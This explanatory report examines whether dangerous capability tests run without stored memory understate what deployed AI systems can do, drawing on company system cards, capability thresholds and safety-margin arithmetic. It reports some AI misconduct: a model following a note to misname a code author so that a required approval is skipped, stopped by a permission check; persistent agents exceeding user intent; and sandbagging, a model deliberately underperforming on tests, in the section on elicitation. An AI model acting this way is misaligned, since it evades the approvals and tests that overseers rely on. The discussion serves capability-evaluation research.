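# Testing AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities Without Memory or Personal Context

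## How memory and personal context work in an AI system

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network, or can help a person do it. AI companies run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide how strongly to protect it. Many are memoryless tests, in which the model receives each task with some instructions and perhaps a few tools, but no information from earlier tasks.

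Many deployed products keep notes from one conversation to the next and hold information about the user's job, projects and preferences. If that material makes a product more capable, a test without it could understate what the product can do. Whether it does depends partly on what the material is and how it reaches the model. In products now in wide use, the material is mostly stored text.

### The model and the system around it

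A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the rules for computing with them. The developer sets the weights during training and usually doesn't change them after release. The model takes in text and produces text. Its context window is the amount of text it can read at once, and everything relevant to the next output has to fit in it: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents and the conversation so far.

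An AI model needs other software to open a file or look up last week's conversation, and the model and that software together make up a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, try to distinguish models from systems precisely enough for regulators to use the definitions. They define a model as trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. Under their test, a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. This includes the weights and any adapter, a small trained add-on that adjusts the weights. A document database and a memory store hold data rather than trained parameters, so they are part of the system but not the model.

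This matters for testing because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a model can pass rigorous safety assessments and then behave differently when it becomes part of a system with additional components. The titles of company documents don't reliably show whether they describe a model or a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters outside the model.

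### From a note to the context window

Suppose a small team uses an AI coding assistant to build a booking website for a climbing gym. In the first session, the assistant can open the project's files but has no notes on them. It runs the automated tests, and they fail. After several wrong guesses, it finds that the tests only work if a local database is already running, which the project's files don't mention.

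A session is one continuous interaction in one context window, and the window's contents are lost when the session ends. Each session of Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Without a memory store, the model would run into the same failing tests in the second session on the booking website and repeat the same search.

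Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for software developers, explains how a store preserves information after a session ends. The model cannot access a disk directly, so it outputs a structured request, such as a "create" command with a file name and the text of a note (for example, "Start the local database before running the tests"). The developer's application carries out the request, saves the file in storage that the developer controls, and returns a confirmation.

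When the next session opens, Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The model outputs a "view" command, and the application returns a list of files. The model requests the relevant file, and the application adds its contents to the conversation. The context window now contains the line about the database and the team's new request, and the next output depends on both. The assistant starts the database, and the tests run. The weights have not changed since the first session, so the note affects the output only as text in the context window.

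Claude Code automatically loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes at the start of every session. Anthropic's chat product can also search a user's past conversations, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context window. A survey of the field, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), classes such text as external memory even while it is in the prompt, because the lasting copy is in the external store.

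Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe the whole cycle with three operations. Write M for the memory state, meaning everything the system has stored at a given moment, and φ for what the latest step of work produced, such as an error message or a partial plan. Then:

- Formation, F(M, φ), picks out what may be useful later and adds it as candidate notes.
- Evolution, E, takes the result and tidies it, for instance by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding notes of little use. Its output is the new M.
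- Retrieval, R(M, o, Q), selects the notes that fit the current observation o and the task Q.

The system's next action depends on o, Q and what R returned. A system does not have to run all three operations at every step. Some retrieve only once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve throughout.

Information can be lost at any of these points. Formation may skip a detail that later matters, and evolution may overwrite a note that was right. A note can also stay in the store but rank too low in a search for the system to find it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". The survey adds that irrelevant or conflicting notes can make performance worse. If the gym's team changes its database in session 40 and the old line stays in the file, the system may start the wrong database in session 41.

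### What a store can hold

By the sixtieth session the assistant's store holds much more than one line about a database. The contents fall into four kinds.

| Kind of content | Example from the booking website |
|---|---|
| Facts about a user | The lead developer wants short explanations and dislikes adding new software libraries |
| Facts about a project | The payment code is in one folder; the tests need a local database |
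| Lessons from past attempts | Saving copies of the calendar page to speed it up caused double bookings |
| Reusable procedures | A script that builds the site, runs the tests and publishes a trial version |

Hu and colleagues describe roughly the same kinds of memory under other names. They separate factual memory, about users or the environment, from experiential memory, which includes strategies and executable skills. They also count raw records of past work as memory. A system can replay those records directly or draw lessons from them.

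Personal context is the information about a particular user, their projects or their organisation that an AI system can draw on. The most familiar kind is facts about the user. Anthropic says the memory in its chat product may cover facts such as the user's role, the people and places in their life, their communication preferences and their ongoing work. The product saves these as separate topics during the conversation. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, though users can choose to include them. It never saves government ID or financial account numbers, even on request.

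Personal context and persistent memory overlap, but either can exist without the other. Claude Code also loads instruction files that people write themselves, and a company can install one of these on every employee's machine. If the gym's team wrote such a file before the first session, the assistant would have personal context without any memory of past sessions. Memory can also exist without personal context, since a saved lesson about why calendar pages go wrong may have nothing to do with any particular person or organisation.

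The kinds of memory also differ in how reusable they are. A fact about where the payment code sits saves time only on this website, while the lesson about double bookings could help with any booking system. A procedure is more reusable than either, since the assistant can run it instead of working the steps out again. One example in Hu and colleagues' survey is Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and builds up a library of successful behaviours saved as code. Anthropic advises users to put multi-step procedures in separate "skills", which load only when a task needs them, rather than in the file that loads in every session. Long files take up room in the context window, and the model follows them less reliably.

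For software projects, Anthropic recommends setting up the memory store on purpose instead of letting notes pile up. In the first session, the assistant creates a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any start-up script. In each later session, it reads these files first and updates the log before the session ends. Suppose the gym's team asks the same model for group bookings in either session 1 or session 60. In session 1, the assistant would have to explore the code and find out how to run the tests, and it might try the idea that causes double bookings. In session 60, it would already have a map of the code, a warning about the calendar and a working script.

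### Four levels, from frozen to changing weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning as any mechanism by which an AI system's behaviour adapts to its experience after release. It sorts systems into a baseline and three levels, based on where the effects of experience persist.

A frozen system does not adapt. It handles each query independently, so a frozen booking assistant would lose the error message from one turn by the time it reached the next.

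In-context learning, their level CL1, happens within a session. Information builds up over the turns of a conversation and changes later outputs, then disappears when the session ends. The discovery about the database was this kind of learning until the assistant wrote it down.

Storage-based learning (CL2) adds an external store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. Persistent memory works at this level, and the assistant in its sixtieth session is an example.

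Parameter-based learning, CL3, changes the system's parameters in response to experience. An assistant of this type might store the layout of the booking website in its weights instead of in a note. Researchers are working on such methods, but they are less transparent than a memory file. A developer can open the file, correct one line or save a copy of the whole store, called a snapshot. Once an experience is spread across the weights, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, it is hard to tell how far its effects reach and much harder to delete it. Repeated updates can also damage the model's earlier abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude the developer's new versions and one-off retraining by a user because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience.

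One system can combine several levels. A store can belong to one user or be shared by many, so a lesson from one customer's project could in principle carry over to another's.

The paper puts all of this into one expression. A system draws its output from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state. The dot stands for any possible output, so the expression gives the probability of each output when the state is z and the input is x. It is a distribution because language models involve chance, and the same input can lead to different answers. The state z covers more than notes. It includes the weights, the earlier turns of the conversation, the stored memories and other settings. After each turn an update rule produces a new z from the old one, using the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. Pacchiardi and colleagues index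 the state by session and turn, as z with subscripts s and t.

In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the output distribution depends only on x and is the same for every user on every date. If testers measured how often the system solved a problem at release, the rate for that problem would be the same a year later, apart from chance. The results of one round of testing can therefore apply to the whole deployment.

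The guarantee fails for a system with a memory store. Let x be the request for group bookings. The first session draws its output from p(· | z₁, x) and the sixtieth from p(· | z₆₀, x), where z₆₀ contains the notes left by the 59 earlier sessions. A test with an empty store measures only the first distribution. The system may not be more capable in the sixtieth session, since z₆₀ may be full of stale notes, but the test result alone cannot show whether it is. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should follow systems as they change over many sessions.

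A model tested without memory can still learn within a session, because on a long task with tools it usually sees the results of its own earlier steps. The test leaves out what the model would have carried over from other sessions.

### Evaluations, thresholds, elicitation and safety cases

Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's money, expertise and equipment as a ladder towards it, to which AI can add rungs. A novice and a state laboratory start at different heights, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other very little. A dangerous capability evaluation should therefore name the outcome, the actor, the bottleneck that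 the model removes and the obstacles that remain. The help a model adds is called uplift, measured by how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources open to them. A system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, requires separate tests.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or other measures. For instance, a company might state that it will add stricter filters and guard the weights more closely once a model gives substantial help with biological weapons to people who have only basic training. The company chooses the threshold, which may differ from the point at which harm becomes feasible. Testers then judge whether a model has reached the threshold. If they wrongly conclude that it has, the company burdens the product with unnecessary measures. If they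 miss that it has, the company releases a dangerous product with safeguards meant for a weaker one, and this mistake is more likely when tests leave out something that helps the deployed system.

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Testers try different prompts, supply tools, allow more attempts or more computation, and sometimes fine-tune the model (train it further on relevant examples). They may also test a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, take many steps and keep notes. This effort is necessary because a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, whereas a success shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions. Testers could also supply useful notes from earlier work, and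 a low score without them is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail used the format long before AI developers did. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For AI, one common form is the inability argument, which rests on the claim that the system cannot do the harmful thing. To support this claim, the writer needs to show that the harm requires a certain ability, that the system lacked this ability when testers tried hard to elicit it, and that the system people will actually use is not meaningfully more able than the one tested. If the test used an empty memory store and customers will build up sixty sessions of notes, the last point needs its own evidence.

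## What companies test and what they release

A test with an empty memory store understates what a product can do only if the company releases something different from what it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish system cards, long reports on how they tested a model and what they concluded about its risks. The cards describe time limits, tools and numbers of attempts in some detail, but they mention stored notes much less often. The main exceptions are a biology test that Anthropic ran with and without reports of earlier attempts, and Anthropic's observations of its own staff at work, which include sessions with memory files.

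Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers two versions of a model that share the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. Both companies have released newer models since.

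### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the second threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

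For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated tests and had panels of experts probe Mythos 5 for dangerous help. The model scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.56 on virology questions with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. When asked to design viral DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, it had some success with 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it treats the model as if it had. Stored notes might have raised these scores but could not have changed the outcome, because the stronger safeguards already apply.

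An underestimate would matter more for CB-2, because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 is near that threshold. The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed it came from a planning exercise on plant disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

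Unlike a memoryless automated test, this exercise was run by people who could remember what they learned. A pair could use something they learned on the first day in a prompt on the second. Any human trial of this length provides some of the continuity that a memory store would, although the participants have to spend time carrying the information forward.

Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely came up with approaches that reviewers considered genuinely new and because its strategic judgment was poor. For example, it would go ahead with a plan after pointing out flaws in it. Anthropic called this conclusion much less clear than it was for earlier models.

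The reviewers also reported faults that look more like missing memory. The model gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions and lost track of constraints in long ones. Anthropic expects that better prompting and a better scaffold could reduce the second problem. A file listing each agreed constraint could help, for example. A file of notes seems less likely to supply original ideas, so memory would probably not remove Anthropic's main reasons for keeping the model below CB-2.

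The tests may also overstate what the model can do in use. Anthropic finds that AI capabilities in real settings tend to lag behind results on well-specified tasks. In its experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision. Most users have less of this expertise and skill than Anthropic's testers did, and a year of saved preferences wouldn't make up for the difference. But CB-2 isn't about most users, and a well-resourced team could have both the expertise and a carefully kept store of notes.

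### Automated research and daily use

Anthropic's other two thresholds concern AI systems that act with little human direction. Autonomy threat model 1 covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

In June, Anthropic judged that this threat model applies to Mythos 5. It called the resulting risk very low, based largely on the model's propensity, as measured in alignment tests, and on how well it could act covertly. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the risk estimate to low, citing its greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

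Autonomy threat model 2 covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For AI research, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- The pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

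The clearest example of a company judging a model with memory and context is Anthropic's assessment of whether a model could replace its researchers. Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company no longer relies on those tasks for this assessment. It gives the most weight to its staff's extensive use of the model before release. Staff used the model on their own projects, with their own code and tools, so it had plenty of information about the organisation. In some sessions it also had memory files. The model still did not seem close to replacing the researchers, especially the senior ones.

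Anthropic took a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of a model and used Claude to find mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Two of the published examples involve memory. In one, an employee wanted to merge code that needed two approvals under company rules because an AI agent had written it. The model followed a recommendation in a note from earlier work to name the human as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. A permission check stopped it.

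In the other example, which involved screenshots of a website, the model built a new tool that risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. It later found a note describing a method that had already worked on that project. It switched to that method, which worked in a single run.

This evidence cannot show how much the memory files added, because Anthropic picked the examples to illustrate shortcomings and doesn't compare sessions with and without memory files. The evidence also covers only research and engineering at one company. A company can watch its staff use a model for ordinary work over many weeks, but for CB-2 it has to rely on trials and tests that stand in for months of developing a biological weapon.

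To assess whether AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic relied partly on the trend over time in the Anthropic ECI, a single number that combines many benchmark results. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Both were above the earlier trend by a similar amount. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend if AI were speeding up its own development in a compounding way. In unpublished internal measures, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

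The trend could be right even if every benchmark leaves out memory, as long as this lowers all the models' scores by about the same amount. But if newer models use notes better than older ones, tests without memory would understate how fast models are improving.

In a later card, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research either. In November 2026, however, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. For this threshold, whether past tests used an empty memory store therefore matters much less in practice. It still matters for CB-2, where Anthropic's June decision depended on how capable the model was at the time.

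### OpenAI's levels and tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Testers varied the prompts and scaffolds where relevant, but OpenAI calls the results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". It says longer runs, further training or a different scaffold could reveal greater capabilities.

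The table compares some of the two companies' tests. "Not disclosed" means the company describes the test without mentioning stored notes, skill files or information about a user. The scaffold may still have included some of these.

| Test | What the model had | Material from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: crop protection exercise | A biologist and an AI specialist, for 16 hours | Not disclosed for the model; the people could carry their own work forward |
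| Anthropic: predicting which virus shells will assemble | 24 hours, one graphics chip, no internet, eight attempts | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic: RNA design | 2 hours, one graphics chip, eight attempts | None in the main run; eight scored reports in another |
| Anthropic: internal use | Real projects, code and tools | Memory files in some sessions |
| OpenAI: turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | Source code, the fix, debugging tools, five attempts | Not disclosed |
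| OpenAI: attacks on a browser and an operating system | Web access, up to 64 subagents, many hours | Not disclosed; the experts could not offer ideas |
| OpenAI: debugging research code | 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench Revised) | Competition data and computing power | Scores from up to three submissions on the same problem |

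Several of these tests give the model repeated attempts, which is different from giving it memory. ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts at each flaw, so the model gets credit for anything it achieved in any of them. This raises the score, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that later attempts could draw on earlier ones. In the machine learning competitions, the model can learn from its earlier scores, but only within one problem.

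OpenAI removed human context from its most demanding cyber test. It says that in most vulnerability research with AI, a human expert directs the work by sharing what they know, pointing the AI at a promising part of the software and steering it away from dead ends. To test full autonomy, OpenAI limited its experts to supervising for safety and checking the results.

Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The adaptation built on earlier work, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it took place in the same session. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. An expert's guidance or notes from past projects might have made Astra faster, but they could not have moved it to a higher level, since Critical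 is the highest.

The biology results leave more room for an underestimate. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative score on three of four tests for this. To reach Critical, a model must be able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts unpublished experimental results, and Astra passed none. It came closest on predicting which modified virus shells package well, with a correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On another test, involving mutations of a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. A small gain from drawing on earlier attempts could change the virus shell result, but passing the protein test would take a large gain.

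One test of AI self-improvement used 41 bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI puts below its indicative threshold for High. A research assistant that had worked in the same code for weeks might know where such bugs tend to be, but the test didn't measure how much that would help.

OpenAI soon reached a different judgment on self-improvement for a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, a November 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes, lists Astra at High for self-improvement and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. It lists both models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

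OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. This gives the model some of the project information that a working scientist would have, but the information is prepared for the test rather than built up by the model over time.

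### Products that carry work forward

Anthropic's products include memory across chats, automatic notes in Claude Code, a memory tool for developers and reusable skills. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic lists memory among the improved capabilities and says the models can work on their own for longer than any earlier Claude model. In these products, the model often starts a session with more information than it had in the automated biology tests.

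On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, and follows up with people by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI tested how this persistence affected the agent's behavior. In one experiment, a dot received a task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. Limits on what it could do often changed along the way without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged the dot for going moderately beyond what the user intended in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. It saw no severe breaches in either version.

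OpenAI did not report a similar comparison for dangerous capabilities. For biology and cybersecurity, it refers readers to the results for GPT-6 Astra, and it gives no separate assessment of AI self-improvement for dots. OpenAI reasons that dots use existing model and agent capabilities, and that persistence is not new. This is good enough for cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the top level. In biology, Astra is between High and Critical, so a dot that had worked on one research project for months could in principle reach Critical even though the tested model did not, and OpenAI's results don't settle whether it would.

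OpenAI expects some attackers to work over many sessions. Its analysis of cyber threats describes how a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful operation. In biology, it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their problem. OpenAI mainly addresses the risk of such attacks through safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and bans.

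### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets a voluntary standard for this kind of testing and helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for the most serious risks, and to minimise the chance of eliciting too little.

The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers should match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They should also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding and tool access. That context includes the products the company plans to build around the model.

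The requirement can naturally be read to mean that a company planning to sell an agent with persistent memory should test the model with comparable memory, but it doesn't specify what that memory should contain. An empty memory tool would match the product on a customer's first day, but not after sixty sessions. An attacker might also fill the memory more carefully than a typical customer would, a case that the standard on matching misuse actors seems to cover.

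### A biology test with and without earlier attempts

Of the tests in the table, only Anthropic's RNA design test compares results with and without material from earlier work. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment, but don't know what the experiment measured. They build a model of how sequence relates to score, use it to predict the scores of other sequences, and design new sequences to score as high as possible.

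In the main run, Mythos 5 had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Each of its eight attempts started without reports from earlier ones. Its average was above the 90th percentile of human participants on prediction and above the 75th on design, where one attempt beat the best human.

Anthropic then ran the task again, this time giving the models eight reports that Mythos Preview had written after its own attempts, along with the scores, and telling them to improve on those attempts. This resembles a memory store that two models share. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except overall prediction, where the reports made little difference or slightly lowered the score. Its predictions improved most for the highest-scoring sequences, which matter most for designing better ones. Anthropic suggests that the models used the reports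 to concentrate on those sequences at the expense of the rest.

Mythos 5 also outperformed every other model on most measures when it could use the reports. Anthropic concludes that the model becomes more capable on long scientific tasks where it can learn from earlier results and try again. This supports the worry about testing models without memory, in a field close to the CB-2 threshold.

However, the run with reports also allowed 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and two million tokens instead of one. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the extra time and computation. To isolate the effect of the reports, Anthropic would have to test the model under the higher limits both with and without them. The published comparison therefore doesn't show how large any underestimate is, even for this one task.

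## When a test without memory can and cannot set an upper limit

When a company says that a model is below a capability threshold, it is making a claim about everything people will do with that model after release. But its tests only show what the model did on some chosen tasks over a few days or weeks. The company is therefore treating the results as an upper limit, which means assuming that no deployed system built on the model will do meaningfully better. Memory can make that assumption false, though it makes no difference for some tasks.

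### What the testers stand in for

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety nonprofit, makes the upper limit part of the definition. A capability evaluation, in this sense, produces a number that is at least as high as the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Testers get this number in four steps:

1. They choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) a model inserts into a company's code each month.
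2. They build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
3. They elicit the best performance they can on the proxy task.
4. They use the result to estimate a limit for the original measure.

In the third step, testers replace a person or model they don't trust with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by what the stand-in replaces.

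Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. A red team plays the attacker. If the company hires 100 full-time contractors, the team is probably larger than the whole pool of lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each member is probably more skilled. Whether the limit holds depends mostly on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the adversaries'.

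Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on how dangerously the model itself might perform if something in its deployment inputs unlocks behaviour that the tests didn't show. The main concern in the essay is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. To rule this out, testers might fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps.

Memory is mainly a problem for generalization-bounding elicitation, because stored notes are deployment inputs that can make a system more capable without anyone intending it. A coding assistant with notes from sixty sessions on a company's servers might be much better at attacking those servers, even if every session was ordinary maintenance. A red team that starts with an empty memory store would miss this, however skilled it is.

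An attacker who deliberately builds up notes is easier to test for, because a red team can use the same memory feature. But the comparison of labour then has to include elapsed time as well as total hours. A hundred contractors working full-time for two weeks put in about 8,000 hours, four times what one attacker could in a year of full-time work. If each contractor has a separate memory store, however, no store contains more than two weeks of experience.

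Redwood Research limits its argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. A growing memory store breaks this condition. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk about AI agents that keep learning, Chan similarly argues that many safety methods assume a single static model and don't suit one that keeps changing.

The essay proposes dividing a deployment into short periods, treating conditions as constant within each one, and repeating the evaluation every period. This gives the developer time to respond if capabilities rise, as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers. The approach can also work for memory, but only if each evaluation includes the material stored by then.

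### How large a margin memory might need

A company can also leave room for error by acting before a model reaches the threshold. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for improvements to the model after a test. The developer might make these before its next round of testing, or reckless or malicious outsiders might, especially if someone steals the weights.

Ways to improve a model after its initial training include memory, web browsers, better prompts and scaffolds. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls these techniques post-training enhancements. Five extra points on a maths test may not represent the same improvement as five on a coding test, so the paper converts gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase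 training compute, the amount of computation used in training, to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

They calculate it as follows:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

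One of their examples is a form of memory. Researchers gave language models a database of short passages, and software looked up the passages most similar to the text so far to help predict the next word. On one dataset, a model with 172 million parameters and the database beat a model with 7.5 billion parameters and no database. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about 43 times as much training compute, and the database helped the smaller one at least as much as that increase in compute would have. On another dataset, the database helped as much as multiplying training compute by 8 for one size of model and by 17 for another. On two more datasets, it made almost no difference.

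The value of memory depends heavily on the task, even with the same technique. These figures also come from predicting words with a fixed database, which is very different from an agent using its own notes. Reflexion, another system in the paper, is closer to that. After GPT-4 attempts a task, Reflexion shows it what it did and what happened, prompts it to explain how it could have done better, and adds the answer to the prompt for the next attempt. This improved GPT-4's results on reasoning, programming and multi-step text tasks.

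Davidson and colleagues don't calculate a gain for Reflexion. They argue that the measure stops being meaningful for many agents that store memories, run code or browse the web, because a bare model of any size can't do those tasks. They suggest comparing two agents instead. For memory, testers could run the same agent with and without its store, then estimate how much more training the version without it would need to perform as well.

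Suppose the deployed system performs like a memoryless one whose model had g times the training compute. A memoryless test then leaves a large enough safety margin only if that more heavily trained model would also stay below the threshold.

To turn g into points on a test, a company needs to know how quickly scores rise with compute. Davidson and colleagues discuss a maths benchmark on which roughly 200 times the compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. They assume that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. On that assumption, the margin would be

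20 × ln(g) / ln(200) points.

A gain of 5 would need a margin of about 6 points, and a gain of 43 would need about 14. With a threshold of 50%, the company would have to act at scores of about 44% and 36%, respectively. These numbers only illustrate the method, because a virology test could have a very different slope. If a skill appears suddenly as models grow, no smooth formula will give a safe margin.

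The paper recommends testing with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a buffer for future enhancements. Its example of a buffer is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks.

METR's own experiments are some evidence that a modest margin could be enough. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate only to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to dramatically improve a model that has already been competently trained as an agent, though it still expected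 substantial room for improvement.

However, we can learn little about memory from that result. METR's tasks didn't let agents submit several answers and get feedback on each, so METR left out agents like Reflexion that depend on this. The models are also more than three years old, and newer ones may make better use of notes.

### How learning can change the verdict

A memoryless test can miss a threshold even when each note helps only a little. Suppose that an agent breaks into a practice network in 20% of attempts, and the company's threshold is a 50% chance of success within three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore

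1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%,

which is just below the threshold.

Now suppose the agent keeps notes on each failure. Its chance is still 20% on the first attempt, but if that fails, it has a 30% chance on the second, and if that fails too, a 40% chance on the third. It fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.336, so its chance of success is 66.4%. The same model crosses the threshold only when it can learn from its failures. Bad notes would instead lower its chance of success.

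| Chance on each attempt | Success within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory: 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% |
| Useful notes: 20%, 30%, 40% | 20% | 44% | 66.4% |
| Misleading notes: 20%, 15%, 10% | 20% | 32% | 38.8% |

In this example, the company could make up for the missing memory by allowing more attempts. Five independent attempts without notes give a 67.2% chance of success, slightly more than three with useful notes. But this doesn't work if the chance of success per attempt without notes is close to zero, for instance because the agent spends its whole time limit on every attempt rediscovering how the network is laid out.

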